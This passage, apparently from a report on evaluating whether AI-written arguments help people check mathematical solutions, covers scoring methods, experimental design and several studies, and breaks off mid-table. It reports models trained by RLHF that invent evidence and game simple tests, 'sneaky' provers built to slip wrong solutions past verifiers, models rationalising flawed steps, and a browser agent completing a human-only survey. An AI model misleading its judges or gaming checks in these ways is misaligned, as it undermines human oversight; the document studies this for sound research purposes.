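Small numbers of solutions cause another difficulty. If a judge rejects every wrong solution, *H* is 1 and *z*(1) is infinite. One remedy that Stanislaw and Todorov describe is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong solutions, and to do the same for false alarms and correct solutions. A judge who rejects four out of four wrong solutions then has a hit rate of 4.5/5 = 0.90 and a *z* of 1.28. A judge who rejects twenty out of twenty has a *z* of 1.98. Both judges rejected every wrong solution, and the difference in *z* comes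 mostly from the number of solutions.

Combining everyone's verdicts before calculating *d'* avoids infinite values, but Stanislaw and Todorov recommend it only for people with similar sensitivity and bias. If half the judges behave like the unaided group and half like the aided group, their combined hit rate is 0.70 and their combined false-alarm rate is 0.30. The resulting *d'* is 1.05, which is lower than any individual judge's.

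The base rate can also affect how judges behave. People who know or suspect that most solutions are wrong have good reason to reject more of them, which changes *H* and *F* even though their formulas don't include the base rate. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a test of this in which models judged whether a text was AI-written, after a prompt told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were. Moving from 20% to 80% should shift an ideal observer's log-odds for every text by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77 and leave sensitivity unchanged. Both groups of judges in an experiment on solutions therefore need the same information about the base rate. This is hard to arrange, because people who see one critique after another may conclude that most of the solutions are bad.

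Knowing the base rate can also leave judges with little reason to check solutions. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a judge with a *d'* of 1.095 who sets the best possible criterion will be right 90.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge who rejects every solution without reading it.

### Scoring the location of an error

When judges must find the faulty step in a solution, a better baseline than random guessing is the score of someone who always picks the most common error position. Real errors are rarely spread evenly across steps. If a solution has five steps and most errors occur in the last two, a judge can beat the 20% expected from random guessing without reading anything.

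Exact matching is harsh on judges who point to the step just before or after the recorded one, as many careful readers of the pen solution would. The experimenter could accept any step within one of the recorded error, but this makes guessing much more successful. In a five-step solution, a random guess is then right 52% of the time, and always choosing the middle step is right 60% of the time. To compare the two rules, one can calculate how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

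(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, 50% under exact matching and 70% under near matching are equally good, since both come to 0.375. For a two-step solution like the pen example, near matching would accept any answer.

The experimenter must also decide whether to score error location as a share of the solutions judges reject or of all wrong solutions. Suppose that both groups judge 100 wrong solutions. The unaided judges reject 60 and locate the error in 45 of them, while the aided judges reject 80 and locate the error in 52. The aided judges therefore locate the error in a smaller share of the solutions they reject (65% against 75%) but in a larger share of all wrong solutions (52% against 45%). The first comparison is misleading because the additional solutions that the aided judges reject are probably harder. The second is safer, provided that the experimenter also reports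 false alarms.

Location scores can help show whether judges reject a solution for a good reason. Chen and colleagues found that their model judges named the criterion the recommendation actually violated in 98.1% of hits, so the judges were not catching errors simply by rejecting almost everything.

### Scoring confidence

Two judges may both accept the $30 solution, one with slight doubts and the other with complete certainty. Accuracy treats them the same. To distinguish them, the experimenter can ask for a probability *p* that the solution is wrong and compare it with the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the solution is wrong and 0 if it is correct. The Brier score is the squared difference:

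Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the judge gave to the truth. Lower is better for both.

| Judge's probability that the $30 solution is wrong | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Both scores reward honest reporting. If a judge believes that the solution is wrong with probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* = *q*. The log score has the same property, but its penalty for misplaced certainty has no upper limit, so one mistaken "0%" can dominate a group's average. Experimenters who use it usually restrict the probabilities, for example to between 1% and 99%.

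These scores can detect harm that doesn't change a judge's verdict. Suppose a judge accepts the incorrect pen solution, giving it a 40% chance of being wrong, then reads that the price works out to 75 cents a pen and lowers that figure to 5%. The judge still accepts the solution, so accuracy doesn't change, but the Brier score worsens from 0.36 to 0.90.

Judges are well calibrated if their probabilities match the frequencies, so that 80% of the solutions they rate "80% likely to be wrong" are wrong. A judge can be well calibrated without any skill at checking solutions. If nine solutions out of ten are wrong, a judge who answers "90%" every time is perfectly calibrated and gets an average Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent. Brier scores, like accuracies, are therefore not comparable between sets with different base rates.

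Confidence is useful if it is lower when the judge is mistaken, because someone can then recheck the low-confidence cases. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one model's average confidence was 91.3 when it rightly accepted a recommendation and 75.6 when it wrongly rejected one. Another model's averages were 94.9 and 94.4, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong rejections. People's confidence may follow either pattern.

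The wording of a confidence scale also matters. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who is guessing between two verdicts might enter 0, for "no confidence", or 50, for "an even chance". The experimenter can't compute a Brier score without knowing how that person read the scale.

### Scoring time

Judges who take longer usually make fewer mistakes, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long they spent. Judges who are given an argument also need time to read it. At 240 words a minute, a 120-word argument takes 30 seconds, which would leave only 15 seconds for the solution under the 45-second limit that Kirchner and colleagues used.

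An experimenter can give both groups the same total time, which tests whether reading the argument is a better use of half a minute than further checking. Or the aided group can have 75 seconds and the unaided group 45, which keeps the time for checking equal. But any advantage might then come from the extra half-minute, during which judges can keep thinking about the problem. A third group with 75 seconds and no argument would show whether it does.

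Without a time limit, the experimenter has to weigh speed against accuracy. Correct verdicts per minute may seem the natural measure, but it rewards guessing. Someone who clicks at random every five seconds will produce six correct verdicts a minute when half the solutions are wrong, far more than anyone who reads them. It makes more sense to ask what else the time could buy. Three unaided judges who are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently will reach the right majority verdict 78.4% of the time. If an argument triples the time per solution and raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, a vote would have done as well. (In practice the vote would do somewhat worse, since people tend to make mistakes on the same solutions.)

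### Why helpfulness ratings are not enough

Asking judges whether the argument helped would be much simpler. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of this kind in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*. Their participants, who ranged from undergraduates to professors, tried to prove undergraduate-level theorems with the help of InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4, without knowing which model they had. They then rated each response for correctness and helpfulness. The study did not include separate arguments about a fixed solution.

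| Score | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mathematical information | Actively harmful |
| 1 | Completely incorrect or nonsensical | Very harmful |
| 2 | Multiple critical errors | Somewhat harmful |
| 3 | At least one critical error or multiple small ones | Unlikely to help or hurt |
| 4 | Minor errors, but otherwise mostly correct | Somewhat helpful |
| 5 | One or two minor errors, but almost entirely correct | Very helpful |
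| 6 | Completely correct | Definitely helpful |

Participants' ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83 across the rated responses, excluding those with no mathematical content. Because the correctness scores were also participants' opinions, the correlation shows only that people who thought a response was right tended to find it helpful, and doesn't establish that helpfulness is a good substitute for correctness.

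Before each conversation, participants rated how confident they were that they could solve the problem alone. Collins and colleagues found cases where participants with low confidence rated a response "completely correct" when it wasn't. One such response treated a matrix as equal to its transpose, which is not true of every matrix. One participant admitted afterwards that they had often been too lazy to check long responses. They recalled accepting a claim about approximating numbers by fractions and discovering only in the final review that it was false.

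A judge in this position can't usefully rate an argument. An annotator who accepts the pen solution because of the 75-cent check will think the check helped, and the more persuasive the mistake, the higher the rating.

Even people who can check the mathematics may rate an AI response's helpfulness on something other than its effect on their verdict. A GPT-4 response with multiple critical errors scored 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness, because it had the structure of a correct proof and mentioned a relevant theorem. Some completely correct responses scored only 3 for helpfulness, for instance because they were too long. These ratings are reasonable, because the question was how much the response would help someone *solve* the problem. An experimenter could use helpfulness ratings to find out whether people would want to use a tool, but would need their verdicts and an answer key to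 find out whether they judge better with it.

### Judgements are not independent

If 40 judges each assess 20 solutions, the resulting 800 judgements contain less information than 800 judgements by different people about different solutions. Judges differ in mathematical ability and in how readily they reject solutions, so one person's verdicts resemble each other. Verdicts on the same solution also resemble each other, because some solutions are easier to judge than others.

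A mixed-effects logistic model allows for both. Let *W* be 1 if the solution is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and let *A* be 1 if the judge has read an argument and 0 otherwise. For judge *j* and solution *i*:

ln[*P*(reject) / *P*(accept)] = β₀ + β₁*W* + β₂*A* + β₃*WA* + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of rejection. The term *u*ⱼ is judge *j*'s tendency to reject, and *v*ᵢ is solution *i*'s tendency to be rejected. The model treats each as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates how widely the draws vary.

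The coefficient β₁ measures how well unaided judges separate wrong from correct solutions, β₂ measures how much the argument raises their readiness to reject correct ones, and β₃ measures how much it improves the separation. In the worked example, ignoring differences between judges and between solutions, β₁ = 1.79, β₂ = 0.98 and β₃ = 0. An experimenter who wants to know whether arguments help people check should therefore look at β₃. (Replacing the log-odds with *z* turns β₁ into *d'* and β₃ into the change in *d'*.)

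A simpler version of the model predicts whether the verdict is right instead of whether it is a rejection. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses this version, with random effects for participants and for pairs of texts, to analyse people's judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a text. The odds of a right answer were 31% lower for AI-written texts. When applied to arguments, this version has the same weakness as accuracy, because it can't distinguish better checking from a shift in the criterion.

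Arguments also differ in quality. A very good argument about one solution and a useless one about another may average out to a small benefit, and a different set of solutions might give a different average. The model can account for this by letting the effect of *A* vary from solution to solution. Without that term, the result tends to look more certain than it is. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgements but treated the 19 tasks as the units of their analysis, because even thousands of judgements on 19 tasks are weak evidence of how a twentieth would turn out.

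### How many judgements are enough

The cost of repeated judgements by the same person can be worked out approximately. If each judge assesses *m* solutions and the correlation between two judgements by the same judge is ρ, the number of judgements has to be divided by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If each judge assesses 20 solutions and the correlation between judgements by the same judge is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. If the experimenter randomly assigns 20 of the 40 judges to read arguments and 20 to work alone, the 800 judgements provide about as much information as 800 / 2.9 ≈ 276 independent ones.

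That greatly affects what the experiment can detect. Suppose accuracy is around 70%. With 800 independent judgements, half in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 percentage points. With 276, the difference would have to be more than 15 points for the same chance. Giving the 40 judges more solutions helps only up to a point, because they can never supply more than the equivalent of 40 / 0.1 = 400 independent judgements. Recruiting more judges is better. Eighty judges with ten solutions each also produce 800 judgements, but these are equivalent to 421 independent ones.

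An uneven base rate reduces precision further. If 90% of the solutions are wrong, each judge sees about two correct ones, so the false-alarm rate in each group is based on only 40 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, the difference between 20% and 40% in the worked example would then be about two standard errors, which is barely detectable. With equal numbers of wrong and correct solutions, each group would have 200 judgements for each rate.

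### The same judges or different ones

The 800 judgements are equivalent to only 276 independent ones because chance may put better judges in one group. The experimenter can avoid this by having every judge assess ten solutions with arguments and ten without, so that each person's general ability cancels out of the comparison. If the argument helps everyone equally, the same correlation of 0.1 then makes the 800 judgements equivalent to 800 / 0.9 = 889 independent ones. The smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect falls from 15 points to about 9.

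The drawback is that judges may apply what they learn from an argument to later problems shown without one. For example, someone who reads that the shop sells only whole packs may look out for rounding in every later problem. The experiment then underestimates the benefit of the arguments, because they have also helped with the unaided solutions. Judges also improve with practice and get tired. If they all did the unaided solutions first, practice would make the arguments look more helpful than they are, and fatigue would make them look less helpful.

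Randomizing the order spreads the effects of practice and fatigue over both conditions. Judges should also see each solution only once, with an argument for half the solutions and without one for the rest, so that no one remembers an earlier verdict. Collins and colleagues similarly gave participants a different problem for each model. The image-training study used two sets of images and swapped their order between participants, which keeps any difference in difficulty between the sets from biasing the comparison. Swapping the sets doesn't remove the effect of practice, because everyone had already practiced on the first test when they took the second.

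Carro and colleagues asked judges for a verdict both before and after the argument, which shows directly which judgements changed. But judges might change some verdicts on a second look even without an argument, and they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. The experimenter can estimate the effect of a second look by having some judges reconsider for the same length of time with nothing new to read.

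If learning between conditions is likely to be strong, separate groups are safer despite the larger number of judges they require.

### Judges who secretly use chatbots

Scoring people's judgements assumes that they form the verdicts they give. Online participants can paste a problem into a chatbot, which would give them AI help even in the unaided condition.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how often participants used AI in a survey about drones and privacy, which involved no mathematics. They recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites that supply paid participants. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted text as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted to using AI. In the basic five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and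 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They cite earlier estimates that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI in a summarizing task and that 34% of participants in an online survey reported using it.

Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a chatbot, and their groups were small, with about 50 people in each. Their method also relies on written answers, whereas a judge of mathematics only clicks "correct" or "incorrect". A judge could photograph the screen and click whatever a chatbot recommends, without pasting anything. People may also be more tempted to use a chatbot for mathematical problems with a bonus for accuracy than for questions about their own opinions.

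If judges who use a chatbot perform equally well with and without the argument, they reduce its measured effect. A true gain of 10 percentage points shrinks to 9.2 points if 8% of judges use a chatbot, and to 1.6 points if 84% do. Unequal use distorts the result more. Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with the argument, and that a chatbot is right 95% of the time. If a fifth of the unaided judges consult a chatbot and none of the aided judges do, the unaided group scores 75%, which halves the measured gain to 5 points.

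Simple precautions have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the flagged share dropped from 8% to zero, but with so few cases the drop could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk probably reduced chatbot use, but 29.4% of the responses were then low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Discarding suspiciously fast participants doesn't help either. The suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

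Browser agents, which can fill in forms on their own, could avoid some of these checks. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three of them on their survey. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. When the survey asked for human answers only, Anthropic's Claude agent refused all 30 times, and Perplexity's agent completed it 7 times out of 30. The Claude agent entered text without producing copy, paste or keyboard events, so a log of pasting would have missed it, though the absence of keystrokes was a clue. A judgement made with a single click requires no typing, so that clue would be missing, and the experimenter would have to record screens or supervise the judges.

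## How well people check solutions without help

An argument helps only if judges do better with it than without it. How well they do without it depends on who they are, the kind of mistake and how the solution is written. The studies in this section measure that baseline, so none of them adds a separate argument to the solution.

### Reading proofs

Researchers in mathematics education studied how people check written mathematics long before language models produced any. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden interviewed eight undergraduates about four attempts by other students to prove that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. Only one attempt was a proof. Another proved the converse, so a reader could check every line and still miss that it proved the wrong statement. At first, about half of the students' judgments were correct, whereas rejecting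 all four attempts would have been correct for three of them. By the end of the interview, about four in five of their judgments were correct.

The students improved by rereading the attempts and talking about them. The size of the gain is uncertain because eight students judging four attempts gives only 32 verdicts, but the result suggests that people can judge much better after a second look, even without being given an argument.

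Keith Weber's *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008) describes eight mathematicians thinking aloud as they read purported proofs. They sometimes proved a doubtful step rigorously and sometimes reasoned informally or tried an example. They also read differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written the proof, so judges' beliefs about the author may affect how well they check solutions without help. Sun and colleagues' grading examples present each solution as a student's attempt, whereas Kirchner and colleagues told their judges that an AI was explaining the problem.

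In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 beginning undergraduates as they judged short proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often. This suggests that they were working out the unstated reason why one line follows from another, and a reader who never does that is unlikely to notice a missing step.

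The mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether even these short proofs were valid. An experimenter who scores verdicts against a single answer key will therefore mark some experts wrong for applying a different standard.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A proof has no final answer that a reader can check separately, but a solution to a word problem does. Sun and colleagues wanted to know how well people and models judge the reasoning when checking the answer is no use. They built a dataset called VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), which contains 1,001 flawed solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, all with the right final answer. They made them in four ways:

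- They removed a premise from the problem, so that the solution relies on a number that appears from nowhere.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write circular reasoning, which asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

For the pen problem, a solution with a deleted step might read "40 / 12 = 3.33, and 4 × 9 = $36", with no mention of rounding up.

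The human judges were 195 American adults with at least a secondary education, recruited through Prolific. Each solved three GSM8K problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. Three of the nine solutions were correct, three had wrong answers and three came from VAIR. Participants could use calculators, and half solved their problems before grading. The median participant spent 38 minutes on the twelve items, about three minutes each. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on a larger set of the same four kinds of task.

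| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Accept a correct solution | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Reject a solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Reject a right answer with invalid reasoning | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

People were 6.3 percentage points worse at grading VAIR solutions than at solving problems. Sun and colleagues regard this gap as small, but guessing gives the right verdict half the time and almost never gives the right answer to a word problem. Relative to guessing, people were clearly better at solving than at grading.

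Kirchner and colleagues point out that many methods of scalable oversight assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. In Sun and colleagues' study, people judged answers faster than they produced them, but no more accurately.

People rejected 16.9% of correct solutions, so their sensitivity (*d'*) was about 1.8 for solutions with wrong answers and 1.6 for VAIR solutions. These values are probably a little low because they pool everyone's verdicts. To help people with grade-school problems, an argument would have to improve on roughly these levels. The participants probably did most of the work themselves, although they were online and unsupervised. Sun and colleagues disabled copy and paste and threatened to reject anyone who used AI, and people who had relied on a current chatbot would have solved far more than 81% of the problems.

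### Missing steps

People's accuracy on solutions with a deleted step was close to chance, possibly because readers fill in small gaps without noticing. In one VAIR problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution goes from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to the 25 miles between the stops without showing the subtraction of 15, which most readers can do in their heads.

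Another explanation is that readers notice the gap and don't mind it. The grading instructions list "logical leaps" among the significant errors, but only one of the six worked examples leaves out a step, and its explanation faults the student only for inventing premises. The instructions are clearer about shuffled steps, with an example that gives 1 out of 3 for presenting the work in the wrong order. A participant who thought the subtraction too obvious to write down would have accepted Henry's solution and been marked wrong. Some of the apparent inaccuracy may therefore be disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out, as with Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians.

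The circular solutions have a similar problem. In one, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution uses an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that he has 20 trucks. But it also includes the remark that 20, when doubled to give the number of cars, completes the set of 60, which is a clumsy but sound check of the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, which Sun and colleagues count as a failure, though a human teacher could have defended either grade.

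### Why models accept flawed solutions

The models' scores varied much more on VAIR than on the other tasks. OpenAI's o1 rejected 25.2% of the flawed solutions, its GPT-5 rejected 51.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, rejected 83.4%. In an earlier abstract, Sun and colleagues gave 48% as the lowest score for frontier models. The current abstract gives 52%, which matches GPT-5's score but leaves out o1's lower one. The models also judged competition questions from MATH, on which they did worse, while people judged only grade-school problems, so the table exaggerates people's advantage over the weaker models.

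Sun and colleagues blame an *answer confirmation bias*, in which a model solves the problem itself, finds that its answer matches the one in the solution, and then accepts steps that don't support the answer. In the graders' written reasoning, they found many cases where a model had solved the problem independently and then either missed the flaw or mentioned something odd and made up a justification for it. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, wrote that Henry's solution never mentions the 15 miles but that the student must have used the figure internally. This evidence is weak by itself, because another model classified the reasoning and agreed with human labels in only about three-quarters of 100 cases, and because a chain of thought may not show how a model reached its verdict.

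Sun and colleagues also studied the internal activations of four open-weight models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these activations whether the reasoning in a solution was valid. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the probe was right 89% of the time on solutions that the model had judged correctly. On flawed solutions that the model had wrongly judged valid, the probe did worse than chance. As the model wrote its evaluation of these flawed solutions, the probe's estimate that the reasoning was valid rose from about 0.5 to over 0.8.

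Sun and colleagues tested whether the correct answer caused the mistaken verdicts by replacing the activations at the final answer with those for a number one higher, leaving the text of the reasoning unchanged. This reversed the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. The correct answer therefore contributes to acceptance, but this doesn't show that the models ignored the steps. A judge who read every step and missed a small gap would also reject a solution whose reasoning led to 25 miles but whose last line said 26.

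People may have a mild form of the same bias, since they rejected 74.5% of the VAIR solutions, which reach the right answer, and 80.3% of those with wrong answers. But the two sets contain different kinds of mistake, which may explain the difference instead. The models' bias also matters when designing experiments in which a model writes arguments about a solution. The model has to evaluate the solution first, and it may defend invalid steps because it agrees with the answer.

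### Solutions that are hard to read

How well people check a solution without help also depends on how it is written. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues showed that training a model to solve more problems can make its solutions harder for people to check. They took a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written derivations and trained it on grade-school problems by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded only correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

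Seventy-five people judged solutions from the starting model and from two stages of this training, with 45 seconds for each. They were less accurate on the trained model's solutions and took longer to reach correct verdicts. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

The main experiment produced 15,983 judgements, about 213 per person. Each judge saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every version of the model, so differences in ability between judges largely cancel out of the comparison. No judge worked for more than four hours or received feedback on their verdicts.

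Kirchner and colleagues excluded four judges who did no better than chance, which raises the average baseline accuracy. They also excluded about a third of the problems in each round, those that a version of the model had solved in all or none of 128 attempts. The results therefore describe problems of middling difficulty for the model.

### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a *prover-verifier game*. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, then learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. When told to be "sneaky", the prover instead learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Both kinds of solution are added to the verifier's training data, and the process repeats. In one of the main runs, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Kirchner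 and colleagues hoped that a solution simple enough for a weak model to check would also be simple enough for a person in a hurry.

This seems to have worked. Over successive rounds, people judged the prover's honest solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and the prover solved considerably more problems than the starting model. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the rates as about 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

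The prover's deliberately misleading solutions became harder for people to judge from round to round, but this finding comes from an earlier pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, with a minute for each solution, so fatigue could explain some or all of the decline, or practice could have hidden part of it. The same pilot produced two other human results, one for a verifier as large as the prover and one for a prover rewarded for convincing the verifier whether or not its solution was right.

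The specific numbers from the 2024 experiment are out of date. The models that Sun and colleagues tested in 2026 solved at least 94.7% of a set that included harder problems, so developers no longer have to choose between 60% and 80% accuracy on grade-school mathematics. The finding more likely to last is that judges' accuracy without help can differ greatly between two models that are equally good at mathematics. An argument may therefore seem much more useful when the solution is rambling than when it is clear. Kirchner and colleagues tested only grade-school problems, which have fairly standard solutions, so the size of the effect in harder mathematics is unknown.

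### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax arose because the same chain of thought had to lead the model to the right answer and also convince a reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and having a second model turn the result into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correct answers, and then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained using roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method was right 22.3% of the time.

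Rewriting thus preserved nearly all of the accuracy. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the single model could not reason before it wrote its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score. They also used small, old models (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and the translator), which explains why even the solver failed on 43% of the problems.

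Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people. They observed that the translator's text became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but this may not make mistakes easier to see. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so it could make a muddled wrong solution look tidy. Their reward partly guards against this because, for wrong answers, it falls as a rewrite becomes more convincing than average. Finding out whether this safeguard is enough would require an experiment with human judges and a mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

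### Solutions trained to win approval

Kirchner and colleagues' first model became hard to check because its reward didn't depend on readers. A reward based on readers' approval can also make errors harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the original model to score well on the reward model. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model can score better by becoming more convincing.

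Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge a model's output in reading and programming, but not in mathematics. In the reading task, 35 people with experience of such work had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its reasons. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The participants did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

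| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% and 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models hardly improved at either task, but people approved of their outputs more often. In the terms used for mathematical solutions, the hit rate in the first row fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. Judges in that condition gave more wrong verdicts than random guessing would have produced, and they were often highly confident in those wrong verdicts.

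Wen and colleagues asked the judges what had misled them. In the reading task, the trained models quoted selectively, invented evidence and wrote consistent arguments for false answers. In the programming task, judges usually tried a few simple test cases. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, and it learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. Its programs were also less readable and had fewer of the common errors that people look for.

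A developer who trains a model on grade-school mathematics can check its answers against a key, so there is less need to reward approval. Proofs usually have no such key. If a person or another model decides which proofs earn a reward, the model being trained has an incentive to win that judge's approval, as in the work of Wen and colleagues. Their results show that this incentive can make people much less accurate at checking answers without help, even without any intention to deceive, but they don't show how large the drop would be in mathematics.

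### Research mathematics

In all the experiments with AI-written mathematics above, a patient adult could have checked most of the solutions, but few people can check research mathematics. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems whose solutions exist but are unpublished, and it has shown how much work this checking takes. The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading scheme. *First Proof* (2026) acknowledges that this made assessment harder, because a human expert had to do it.

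For the second batch, in June, four systems attempted ten problems, and mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) lists four possible ratings: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, requiring major revisions, and rejected. The referees were paid and met for two days, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, whereas peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

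The organisers treated a proof as basically correct if it needed only minor revisions. Several proofs were borderline by this standard, so the grading left the total uncertain, and Scientific American reported that the best system had solved "six or seven" of the ten problems.

A rough estimate from the figures in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) is that the referees agreed on little more than half of the solutions in the second batch, excluding one system's. The batch had 39 solutions, each read by two or three referees. To build a test set for automatic checkers, the researchers discarded that system's solutions, which were full of errors, and kept the others only if the referees agreed. This left 16 of the 29 or 30 solutions from other systems, since the discarded system can have contributed at most ten.

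Of the sixteen proofs the referees agreed on, thirteen were flawed and three were correct. Yet the organisers counted at least ten basically correct solutions from the two best systems together. Unless the test set's definition of "correct" is much stricter than the organisers', the referees must have disagreed about most of the good proofs. That would be natural, because a referee can reject a proof for one serious error but must be satisfied with every step to accept it. Referees who have found no error can still differ about whether a gap needs filling.

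Researchers have dealt with split verdicts in different ways. *RMA* (2026), which reports on a system for research mathematics, had experts separately grade solutions to the first two batches of First Proof. For the first batch, it recorded a solution as inconclusive unless every expert gave the same verdict. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that the third batch used scores from −1 to 1, with two or three referees per submission, and counted a solution as correct at 0.5 or above. If the score is a simple average, a proof counts as correct when one of two referees gives it 1 and the other gives it 0. Wrong proofs could score below zero and a blank scored zero, so a system with no good proof did better by submitting nothing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this scoring accounts for the burden of reading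 incorrect proofs, and warns against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

Thirty reviewers graded the third batch on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to First Proof (2026). Five systems were given ten problems each, and one declined to answer five, so there were at most 45 solutions. Two days of work by thirty people is 60 person-days, or at least 1.3 per solution. By comparison, Sun and colleagues' participants took about three minutes per item. At the research level, an argument could be useful if it saved the referees a few hours, even if it didn't change their verdicts.

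The best system in the third batch, an academic project called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. The referees also scored exposition, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions averaged a negative score. Only one of its solutions was wrong, so the referees judged at least two correct proofs to be poorly written.

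## Changing how the solution is displayed

How well a judge checks a solution also depends on how it is displayed. This complicates any test of whether arguments help, because an argument can make the solution easier to read as well as give reasons. Suppose a critique of the pen solution says, "Step 2 multiplies 3.33 packs by $9, but the shop sells only whole packs." The critique gives a reason to reject the answer, but it also directs the judge to one step and repeats the number that matters. A judge who saw "3.33 packs" on its own in large type might notice the problem without any critique.

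If one group reads a critique of a solution and another reads only the solution as a block of text, the experimenter can't tell how much of the difference comes from the critique's argument and how much from the presentation. Separating the two requires a third group that sees the solution laid out more clearly, with no argument. None of the four studies below has all three groups, because they change only how the model's reasoning is displayed to human judges and include no generated arguments. One used only mathematics, two mixed mathematics with other questions, and one used no mathematics.

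### Interactive versions of the same solution

Zhou and colleagues displayed GSM8K solutions in four formats. They illustrate the formats with a problem about finding the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long (5 × 10 = 50).

| Format | How the tile problem would look |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Paragraphs of working, from 10 × 6 = 60 inches to 50 square feet |
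| Interactive text | The same steps, one at a time, with buttons to go forward and back |
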